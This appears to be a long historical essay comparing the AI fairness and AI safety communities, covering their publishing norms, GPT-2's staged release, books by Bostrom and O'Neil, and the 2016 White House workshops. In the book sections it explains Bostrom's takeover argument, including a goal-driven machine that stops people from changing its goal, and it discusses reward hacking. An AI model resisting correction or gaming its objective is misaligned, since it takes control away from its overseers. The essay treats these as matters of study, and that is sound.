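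One of Crawford and Calo's examples, a program for predicting complications from pneumonia, shows how each side would approach the same error. The program advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records as needing further care, and the program rated them as low risk. Doctors needed to know what would happen to these patients without intensive care. Amodei and colleagues discussed "what if" questions like this at some length and regarded distributional shift as a special case of them. Crawford and Calo would have looked at the hospital's guidelines and the insurance policies that shaped its records.

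The communities shared other interests. Crawford, Barocas, Wallach and two colleagues wrote a 2016 FAT/ML workshop paper on the ethics of "autonomous experimentation in AI", a subject close to safe exploration. Both communities also wanted help from social scientists. Crawford and Calo asked for philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists, and the Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) that the community working on beneficial AI "needs to extend into the social sciences".

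Neither side dismissed the other's main problem as premature. Crawford and Calo mentioned AI researchers who thought the field too young to worry about runaway machine intelligence, but only to complain that the same people were happy to put barely tested systems into social institutions. The safety researchers answered the objection that their own work was premature. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that superintelligence was "still firmly in the domain of futurism", but replied that a better theory would help whether superintelligence arrived in ten years or a hundred. Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down.

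Most of these texts do not mention the other community's central problem, and it is hard to infer a motive from the omission. Soares and Fallenstein left out methods for proving programs correct because "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic". They gave no reason for leaving out discrimination, and they could hardly have said the same about that topic, since the first FAT/ML workshop was held that same month. Their agenda was also limited to tools specifically for aligning superintelligent systems, which would have excluded most fairness research even if few people were doing it. Diakopoulos and colleagues explained why they had omitted privacy and experiments on people, but did not mention machines that escape human control.

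| Text | Object of concern | People at risk | Who should act | Treatment of the other community's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML call in the NeurIPS archive, 2014 | Machine learning in important decisions | Groups already at a disadvantage | Machine learning researchers | No mention |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Superintelligent agents | Humanity | Theorists, starting now | No mention of discrimination; wider ethics set aside: "we largely leave the philosophical questions aside" |
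| Russell and colleagues, for the 2015 open letter | AI | Society, including displaced workers | Researchers in many fields | No mention of biased decisions, in a list that "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list" |
| Diakopoulos and colleagues | Algorithms | Users and social groups | Developers and product managers | No mention of loss of control; two other topics left out as "well-covered elsewhere" |
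| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents in machine learning systems | Users and bystanders | Machine learning researchers | Declined for lack of space: "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" |
| AI Now symposium, as described by NYU Law, 2016 | AI in the near term | Workers, patients and poorer groups | Academics, policymakers and industry | Left to others by choice of period: "the next five to 10 years" |
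| Crawford and Calo, 2016 | AI systems in use | Groups already at a disadvantage | Researchers in many fields, and funders | Called harmful: "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems" |

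## How each community published its work

In 2018, fairness researchers could submit a result to FAT* and present it about five months later to computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. Safety researchers could post a result online the same day for a few dozen specialists who shared their concerns, or withhold it if they thought it too dangerous to publish. Each arrangement suited its community, but neither gave people much reason to read the other community's work.

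### Peer review at FAT*

Anyone could submit a paper to FAT*. Authors registered it under one or more topics, such as machine learning or law and policy, which determined who reviewed it. They removed their names from the paper because authors and reviewers were not supposed to know each other's identities. For the first conference, FAT* took submissions until 6 October 2017, sent decisions on 17 November and held the talks in late February. The committee accepted a quarter of the papers, according to FAT*'s *CFP* for the following year.

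Reviewers judged a study's ethics as well as its technical quality. Researchers who experimented on a live website or used sensitive personal data had to limit the risk to the people involved and avoid unnecessary deception. This mattered because the community often investigated companies without their permission, as Sweeney had done with Google's advertisements.

Giving authors credit was harder, because disciplines count publications differently. A conference paper is often a computer scientist's final publication, whereas scholars in other fields may need a journal article, and a journal may refuse work that has already appeared in full. FAT* therefore let authors choose to publish only an abstract. Those who did still had to pass the same review and give a talk, and reviewers did not know which option they had chosen. For 2019, ACM FAT* also invited short versions of papers that a journal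 was still considering. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected 224 papers from the first four conferences, of which 186 were full-length and 38 appeared in the proceedings only as abstracts.

Laufer and colleagues also e-mailed 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied. One of their main complaints was the quality of peer review, which they blamed partly on the reviewers' varied backgrounds. Several wanted separate tracks with reviewers from the relevant field, but one objected that this would create silos "where papers are reviewed only by members of their own disciplines". FAT* had matched reviewers to topics from the start, so matching had apparently not been enough. A paper that turns a legal idea into an algorithm needs reviewers who can judge both the law and the algorithm, and a lawyer and a statistician may disagree about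 whether it contributes anything. With so few replies, nobody can tell how widespread the complaints were. The mailing list also left out people whose papers FAT* had rejected, who presumably had the most complaints.

Fairness researchers had other outlets too. Barocas and Selbst published their legal argument about big data in a law review, where lawyers and judges would look for it. Data & Society and AI Now wrote reports for officials who needed findings sooner than journals could publish them. Journalists sometimes did the first research. ProPublica released the data behind its COMPAS story, which allowed Chouldechova to test the rival claims about the tool.

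### Datasheets and model cards

The fairness community treated disclosure as a protection, because a defendant cannot challenge a risk score without knowing how it performs. FAT* asked authors at its first conference to put their data and code online as far as ethics boards and intellectual property allowed. Two proposals from these years extended the idea of disclosure to anyone who builds AI systems.

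"Datasheets for Datasets", which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed that the makers of a dataset record why and how they collected the data, whom it covers and which uses it does not suit. The idea came from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and limits. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at FAT* in 2019, proposed a similar document for each trained model, stating its intended uses and its performance for different groups. A lending model's card, for example, would list each group's error rate beside the overall rate, so readers could see if the model misjudged minority applicants far more often than others.

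Both documents were voluntary, and the people filling them in would usually have the most to lose from an unflattering entry. The documents still made omissions easier to notice. For example, a buyer who saw a card with no figures for minority applicants would know to ask for them.

### Preprints and the Alignment Forum

Safety researchers published technical reports on their institutes' websites and papers on arXiv, a server that carries research before peer review. Most machine learning researchers, including many who worked on fairness, also used arXiv. But the safety community held more of its discussion on its own web forums and at invitation-only meetings, such as those in Puerto Rico and Asilomar.

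One of these forums, the Agent Foundations Forum, dated from about 2015. The team behind LessWrong built its successor, the AI Alignment Forum. The new forum had a test version by July 2018 and opened officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its lead developer, Habryka, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that one of the main goals was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical work on alignment.

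The Forum opened with 50 to 100 members, mostly people from MIRI, CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI, and their collaborators. A member's post appeared immediately, and the software copied it to LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. If an outsider wrote something good there, a member could promote it to the Forum. Readers voted on posts and comments, and the votes gave each writer a public score called karma.

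The developers thought this would give faster and more thorough peer review than a journal. For a half-finished idea it probably did, because an author could get objections from several specialists within days and answer them in public. But the critics came from a narrow group, and they could see who had written the post, which FAT*'s rules were meant to prevent. Before the launch, the developers asked 34 invited testers how often they wanted to see each of eight kinds of post. New theoretical work on alignment scored 4.4 out of 5, while interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment scored 2.2. None of the eight categories concerned harm from systems already in use.

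### The case for secrecy

Much of the fairness community's published work embarrassed the owners of systems and helped the people subject to them, so it was clear who benefited from openness. Some safety researchers, however, feared that their own results might help a careless or hostile developer. Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus.

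*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report, suggested assessing the risks of some kinds of AI research before publication, and perhaps sharing certain results only with organisations that met security and ethical standards. It also acknowledged strong reasons for openness, and warned that a company might cite the risk of misuse to justify withholding research when its real motive was to stay ahead of competitors.

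MIRI went much further on 22 November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most new results inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares explained the danger of publishing with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation, which makes computers more reliable but not faster. Probability theory looked equally harmless, but it eventually helped people invent machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which example a new alignment insight would resemble, so it preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a long time.

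Soares had other reasons for keeping research private that had little to do with danger. Researchers at closed retreats reported that they thought more freely when they knew nothing they said would be shared. Writing for outsiders took time, and few outsiders used the results. He also complained that no AI venue would accept a paper whose main achievement was to make its authors less confused about a problem.

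MIRI expected its nondisclosure policy to make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism and work with outsiders on the same problems. It also expected donors to have less to judge it by. The evidence for the policy's benefits came from MIRI's own staff, and the policy kept others from checking whether the research had sped up. MIRI was not typical, as CHAI's students continued to publish in ordinary computer science venues.

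### GPT-2

The best-known test of secrecy came from OpenAI, which on 14 February 2019 announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. It released a much smaller version, and in May it decided to release larger versions in stages, pausing after each to look for harm. The sizes below count parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

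| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI released the full model |

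OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million. Synced (2019) reported the final release on the day it happened.

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that many academic language researchers saw little new in the model and suspected a bid for publicity. Howard, who had helped develop the techniques behind such models, disagreed with the first criticism. He argued that showing something is possible is often the most important step. He was less sure about OpenAI's secrecy, and worked out what it would take to get around it.

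GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, so Howard assumed that an imitator in a hurry would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $53,000. Allowing for mistakes, he guessed $100,000. A government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford that, but a small organisation trying to detect the fakes could not. But an immediate release would give nobody time to prepare. Howard concluded that both options were bad and did not know which to choose.

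Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He wrote that secrecy makes sense for destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive ones lose much of their power once people know about them. His example was photo editing, which helped Stalin erase his enemies from history but which society has coped with because everyone knows that pictures can be faked. Zhang also thought the published samples were too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious agent, and he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the openness that had made the field productive. He argued that if OpenAI really was worried, it should name a date for releasing the model.

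The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that the comparison with Photoshop was too comforting, since fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Some of Zhang's evidence also weakened when he corrected a link to the wrong set of unselected samples and conceded that the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples. In a study that OpenAI cited in August, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The study used the better GPT-2 samples, picked out by people, as a propagandist would also do.

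OpenAI and Howard both drew on a comparison with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly warn its maker and publish the details after a delay. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) questioned this comparison, arguing that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI. A software company can usually repair a flaw once it knows about it, but there is no comparable repair for readers who believe a fake article.

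OpenAI's secrecy delayed replication less than it might have. Connor Leahy, working independently, announced a replication that he intended to release in defiance of OpenAI, but he later changed his mind, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After the August release, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own version of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to copy.

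OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code for misuse or actual cases of it. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had adapted the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The absence of known misuse might mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, that the delay had worked, or that misuse had gone unnoticed.

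The last possibility was realistic because detection was poor. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. If 100 articles out of 10,000 were synthetic, a detector that classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine articles, so only 16 per cent of its warnings would be correct. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the minimum OpenAI thought a working system would need, about 91 per cent of the warnings would be correct.

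Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. GPT-2's low risk was an advantage in setting a precedent, since a mistake would do little harm. But in this precedent a company judged the risks of its own work. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) noted that biotechnology and computer security already had established procedures and institutions for such decisions.

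### Reading across the divide

These habits made it hard for each community to find the other's work. A lawyer who followed FAT*'s proceedings would never come across a Forum post, and a department was unlikely to count Forum karma when hiring. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found mostly practical work on existing systems. They left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, and said that this excluded a significant part of the field. Their review is therefore good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research is broad, but it is little evidence of what Forum members were reading.

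FAT*'s rules did not exclude safety researchers. The conference accepted expanded versions of work that had appeared informally, and its topics included interpreting machine learning models, which interested both communities. But many safety researchers had little reason to submit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* repeats a list by David Krueger, an AI professor, of the reasons he had heard from safety researchers outside universities for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Krueger was writing in 2023 about machine learning conferences, but the same reasons would apply more strongly to a conference on fairness.

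Attitudes to secrecy also differed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support reviewing research for risks before publication. The survey cannot show whether safety arguments had persuaded them or whether cautious people were drawn to safety. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that a company with a stake in a model could use such review to bury an unwelcome finding about it in the name of responsibility, and that reviewers could overstate the "harms" of work by marginalised researchers to suppress it.

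GPT-2's release nevertheless combined some of the two communities' practices. OpenAI had listed biased language among its reasons for caution, and it thanked Ryan Calo, Crawford's co-author on the *Nature* article, for comments on a draft of the February announcement. A team at the University of Oregon tested the model for bias. When OpenAI released the full model after withholding it for nine months, it included a model card, a form of disclosure from the fairness community that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

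The divide in publishing made the separation easier to maintain but came too late to have started it, since the Alignment Forum and MIRI's policy both date from the autumn of 2018.

### What has changed since

Staged release remains in use, but it can fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers began offering controlled access. The motives for withholding research have also changed. From about 2022, according to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish as they turned research into products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff scrutinizing papers, mostly for how they would look. The 2018 report on malicious use had warned of this kind of commercial secrecy.

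More recent criticism concerns whether published work is independently checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and because the sample was small, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for researchers to choose from according to the hazard. The paper also proposes a formal procedure for deciding when information is too dangerous to share, a decision that MIRI and OpenAI had each made for themselves in 2018 and 2019.

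## Popular books and their separate readerships

Conference papers and forum posts had few readers outside the two communities, but eight books published between 2014 and 2019 brought the communities' ideas to a wider public. Three are about losing control of very capable machines: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The other five are about injustice in systems already in use: Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (both 2018), and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019).

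### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reports surveys in which AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, taking the median answers. He thought the experts put too little weight on later dates. His main concern was how quickly a machine might move beyond the human level once it got there. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, explains that Bostrom treats this as a ratio:

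rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. If a human team of fixed size does the work and the difficulty stays constant, the system improves by the same amount each year. Bostrom's "crossover point" comes when the system does most of the work of improving itself. The effort then grows with the system's ability, so progress compounds. But if the difficulty also rises in proportion to ability, progress is steady again.

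The argument for a sudden takeover therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody knew how to measure. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity would stall machines' progress. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outrun the rest of the world, since intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them all. Katja Grace looked for evidence that extra funding speeds up a technology's progress and found surprisingly little. Brundage still thought Bostrom had shown that the risk deserved research.

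Bostrom shares Russell's view that a capable machine would seek resources whatever its goal, and adds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In the version of the paperclip story that GiveWell summarised, the machine starts out managing a factory. A machine clever enough to take over the world would probably realise that nobody wants so many paperclips, but this knowledge would not change its behaviour, because its designers told it to make paperclips rather than to please them.

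A modest target might not help either. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make only a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to recount them. A person would stop because checking takes time and money, but the machine has a reason to stop only if its goal takes these into account.

Bostrom wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone built a superintelligence, and wanted developers to commit to building it only for the benefit of all humanity. He also proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage, who later led the 2018 report on malicious use, found little guidance on which technologies to slow or how.

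Bostrom's first chapter treats the fairness community's subjects as signs of progress. He mentions surveillance software, programs that approve or decline credit card payments, and a US State Department face recognition system with more than 75 million photographs, but does not ask whether they work equally well for everyone. The chapter surveys what AI could do, so the omission is modest. Brundage came closer to the fairness community when he wrote that AI already affected billions of people, and that governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

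### O'Neil's teachers

O'Neil was already describing her book at the first FAT/ML workshop in 2014. She had been a mathematics professor and then a hedge fund analyst, where the 2008 financial crisis convinced her that mathematics was helping to cause harm. In the paperback edition of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2017) uses the title for models that are opaque, unaccountable and applied to large numbers of people, and that tend to punish the poor.

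Her opening example is a system for rating teachers in Washington, DC. Half of Sarah Wysocki's rating came from a "value-added" model, which predicts a class's test scores and attributes any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the teacher. Wysocki had excellent reviews from her principal and from parents, but her score was so low that the district fired her in 2011, along with 205 others.

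O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher by 25 or 30 pupils. Suppose pupils' scores typically differ from their predicted scores by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The average for a class of 25 will then typically be off by 15 / √25 = 3 points. If real differences between teachers are also about 3 points, half of the variation in the teachers' scores is due to luck. A single year's score still contains some information, and several years of results would contain more, but one bad year is weak grounds for firing a teacher.

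Wysocki also suspected that some of her pupils' earlier test scores had been inflated. Many of them came from a school where 29 per cent of pupils had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district's average, yet some could hardly read a simple sentence. Newspapers later found unusually high numbers of erased and corrected answers at 41 of the district's schools, including that one. Teachers there could earn bonuses of up to $8,000 for good results and lose their jobs for bad ones.

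Cheating in one year could ruin the next teacher's score. In a hypothetical class, the pupils deserve an average of 50, but their teacher alters the answers and the records show 60. Classes normally gain 10 points a year, so the model predicts 70. The new teacher raises the pupils from 50 to 62, more than the normal gain, but her score is 62 − 70 = −8.

The district called the erasures "suggestive" but not conclusive, and did not reverse its decision. Wysocki found a job within days at a school in a wealthy part of Virginia. O'Neil complains more broadly that the district could not discover its mistakes, because once it had fired the low scorers it counted them as bad teachers. Her own evidence has a similar gap, since one convincing case does not show how many of the other 205 deserved to keep their jobs. She also concedes that principals can be biased in favour of their friends, which was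 one reason for using test scores.

A researcher who had built value-added models for Washington replied on the website of Mathematica, the consultancy that designed the district's system. The researcher warned against hyped claims, but acknowledged that the models have weaknesses and called it a public service to watch for harmful uses.

O'Neil wanted modellers to accept an ethical code like that of doctors, and she wanted outsiders to audit their work. The software site InfoQ noted in its review that regulation might also be needed. Schrag's *Review of Weapons of Math Destruction* quotes O'Neil calling the choice of what data to include "fundamentally moral".

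### The same mistake with different culprits

School officials in Washington wanted good teaching and rewarded rising test scores, while the factory's owner wanted a useful supply of paperclips and asked for as many as possible. Both chose a measure that stops tracking what they want once someone pursues it hard enough. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his term for this failure in an AI, "perverse instantiation", in which the AI does what people ask, but in a destructive way they did not foresee. In Washington, teachers were the ones suspected of perverse instantiation. If they did alter students' test answers, they were doing what the safety community calls reward hacking.

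Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it is better than people at achieving its goals, whereas the value-added model harmed Wysocki only because a school district acted on its output. O'Neil therefore blames the officials who adopted the score and the consultants who sold it. The district could have ended the harm by rehiring people and dropping the model. Bostrom's story also has a careless designer, but blaming him is of little use once the machine can stop anyone from changing its goal. So Bostrom wants the goal to be right before the machine is running, while O'Neil wants audits of models in use.

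Bostrom's account of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 falls between the two examples. A mutual fund used a program to sell a large number of futures contracts, and the program sold faster when trading volume was high, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of willing buyers. Other firms' programs began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell even faster. Shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value before an automatic halt in trading allowed prices to recover.

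None of the programs involved was very intelligent, and Bostrom writes that the threat was fundamentally different from the one posed by superintelligence. He tells the story because professionals had given a program a sensible instruction that became disastrous when the assumption behind it failed. O'Neil could have used the same case, with more attention to the fund and to whoever lost money. But Bostrom goes on to discuss smarter machines, while O'Neil writes about people whom institutions had already scored and rejected.

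### The other books

Participants at the first FAT/ML workshop had decided they needed stories of wronged people. When O'Neil reported on the workshop on her blog, mathbabe, a reader recommended *The Black Box Society* in the comments as full of examples. In the book, Pasquale, a law professor, argues that companies learn more and more about people while trade secrecy hides how they use the information. His main cases are credit and other reputation scores, search engines and finance. He wants regulators and independent experts to be able to inspect such systems, even where a company has good reason not to publish everything.

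Noble's leading example can be understood without statistics. Around 2011, a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography among its first results. Google later changed the results, but Noble argues that correcting one search at a time is not enough, because an advertising company should not be the public's main guide to information. She wants regulation and publicly funded alternatives. She also expects AI to become a major human rights issue of this century, a long-term concern that does not involve machines escaping control.

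Eubanks, a political scientist, describes an automated welfare system in Indiana, a register for matching homeless people with housing in Los Angeles, and the child-protection tool in Allegheny County that Chouldechova and colleagues studied in their prize-winning FAT* paper. She objected that the Allegheny tool relied heavily on records from public services. A family that pays for private therapy or drug treatment appears in fewer of them than one that relies on the county. The tool also predicted events such as another call to the hotline, which is an imperfect substitute for abuse. The county disputed her account. Eubanks proposes asking whether a tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who were not poor.

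Benjamin, a sociologist, argues that apparently neutral technology can reproduce racial hierarchy, which she calls the "New Jim Code" after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. One of her main examples is a 2016 beauty contest judged by algorithms, in which almost all of the 44 winners were white. She supports tools that work against such hierarchies, including an app that collected spare change to pay people's bail. When she discusses robots, she recalls a 1950s magazine that promised its readers robot "slaves" and asks who imagines having servants, a different question from Bostrom's, which is whether the servants would obey.

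None of these five authors makes runaway machines part of the argument. Tegmark and Russell, however, do discuss discrimination to some extent. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a fictional company that secretly builds a superhuman AI, makes a fortune with it and takes over the world. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls for more safety research and a public debate about what kind of future people want. In a chapter on nearer-term problems, he asks whether "robojudges" could be racist and mentions the finding that software for predicting reoffending was biased against black Americans.

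*Human Compatible* goes further towards a common explanation. Russell makes CHAI's case for machines that remain uncertain about what people want. One of his main examples of a harmful fixed objective was already in use. Social media programs that maximise clicks may learn to change their users' opinions, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. He also discusses the Google program that had labelled a black couple as gorillas. He suggests that its designers probably treated all errors as equally serious, so that confusing a person with a gorilla counted the same as confusing two breeds of terrier. Crawford and Calo's criticism of the same episode is compatible with this explanation, but it supports outside scrutiny rather than the better objective that Russell's explanation implies.

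### Who read them

Endorsements by famous people are the best-documented part of *Superintelligence*'s reception. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, names Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit among the book's admirers. Supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that helped start the modern environmental movement. Khatchadourian calls it a New York Times best-seller, but it ranked only seventeenth on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014. GiveWell recommended the book without accepting all its arguments, and suggested two informal blog posts by Tim Urban for people who wanted something easier. Some people therefore probably knew Bostrom's ideas without having read his book.

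Many AI researchers were unimpressed by Bostrom's views. One prominent researcher said he worried about hostile AI no more than about "overpopulation on Mars". Khatchadourian reports that prominent researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the moral problems of existing technology. Crawford and Calo made a similar complaint in *Nature* a year later.

O'Neil's book was also a best-seller and was longlisted for the National Book Award. It won the Euler Book Prize, which American mathematicians give to books likely to improve the public's view of mathematics. Young (2017) covered it for the education site EdSurge. The Klingenstein Center, which trains school leaders, highlighted her criticism of college admissions, while Actuarial Review's *The Darker Side of Data* highlighted her objection to small samples. O'Neil devotes a chapter to insurance pricing, and actuaries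 build the models that set those prices, so her readers included people whose work she was criticising. Notes on *Weapons of Math Destruction* on a City University of New York course site show that the book was also used in university teaching.

These reviews and endorsements suggest different audiences, with technology leaders and philosophers prominent in one and educators and working statisticians in the other. But they are a poor sample of readers, because reporters tend to cover famous endorsers and a professional magazine reviews books for its own members. Some readers fit neither group. The interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* admired *Superintelligence* partly for its prose, and Barack Obama put *Life 3.0* on his list of favourite books of 2018.

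There is even less evidence about legislators. Bostrom took his warnings to a presidential commission in Washington, and Pasquale testified about algorithms to a committee of the House of Representatives in 2017. Officials clearly wanted to hear from both men, but they may not have read either book. Showing that the readerships were separate would require sales or library records that track the same people across several titles, or a survey asking O'Neil's readers whether they had also read Bostrom. Without such evidence, the number of people who read both is unknown.

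## The White House workshops and reports of 2016

In May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops on AI, with a report to follow later that year. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, was the official most involved, and had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal. Open Legal Blog Archive's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) summarises the announcement, which mentioned both lost jobs and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI. Both communities were able to present their views, but mostly at workshops in different cities.

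### Five workshops

The National Science and Technology Council's final report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), counts five workshops rather than four. The additional one took place at Stanford during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who helped organise the series, still counted four in October 2016.

| Date in 2016 | City | Subject | Main co-host |
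|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects | New York University |

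Speakers in Seattle discussed who is responsible when a machine turns down a loan application, crashes a car or discriminates. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in the city, said that "My Robot Did It" was no excuse (Boyle, 2016, *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*). FAT/ML's organisers had used almost the same phrase a year earlier. Felten told MIT Technology Review (2016) that the government was "nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI" but had to keep it safe and controllable.

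Calo, a law professor at the host university, gave the example of a traveller whom a program has put on a no-fly list. The traveller has no file to inspect, only a computed likelihood of being a problem, so it is unclear how to appeal. In the same interview, quoted in Stanford CIS's *White House, University of Washington Co-host Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, he said he saw no evidence that AI would run amok or bear people ill will. MIRI feared a problem that required no ill will. Nate Soares explained to the White House that summer that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well".

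The Washington workshop was mostly about the benefits of AI. Speakers described software for predicting complications from combat wounds, planning patrols against poachers and tracking sea turtles through tourists' photographs.

### Pittsburgh and New York

The Pittsburgh organisers thought that a lack of confidence in AI's safety was now the main limit on its use. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle passing through roadworks on a rainy night. They wanted AI researchers to work with engineers who specialise in showing that critical systems are safe.

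Carnegie Mellon University held its own technical workshop the day before the public one. The university's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows that Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke there. Neither is on the programme for the public event, where the speakers were mainly professors, federal officials and engineers from companies such as Uber.

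One attendee worried about long-term control took notes on both days. By this account, the audience had between 70 and 100 people at any time, and most talks were about verifying present systems. Several speakers feared that an accident would turn the public against AI, and one official compared this to Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops. Amodei thought it was too early to work directly on superintelligence and recommended starting with the safety of current systems. Mallah warned that even a slight error in a machine's values could have very bad results. The audience listened politely, but nobody asked about his talk in the panel that followed.

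The attendee suspected that some listeners had dismissed Mallah as an outsider, but had not asked them. The notes also focus on long-term control, so they probably exaggerate how often it came up. They do record one question close to the fairness community's concerns, about the consequences of leaving the ethics of AI to the mostly white developers of America and Britain. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, had no direct answer.

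The New York event was the first AI Now symposium. According to the AI Now Institute, a hundred experts met privately during the day and then joined a free public event in the evening. The public tickets were gone within three hours, according to Boing Boing's *White House contends with AI's big social challenges, July 7/NYC* (2016). *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016), a Data & Society message offering colleagues spare tickets, mentioned that many members of the Data & Society network were on the panels.

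The nearest equivalent to the Pittsburgh notes is a GeekWire report, which covers what the panellists said but not how the audience reacted. Latanya Sweeney said she had asked Google to change the system behind the arrest advertisements, but that the company "chose not to do so." She wanted elected officials to control the norms that algorithms follow, and suggested product tests like those in *Consumer Reports*. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind described the independent panel and the strict British privacy laws that governed his company's work with hospital data. Sweeney replied, with some sarcasm, that he could have started much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data".

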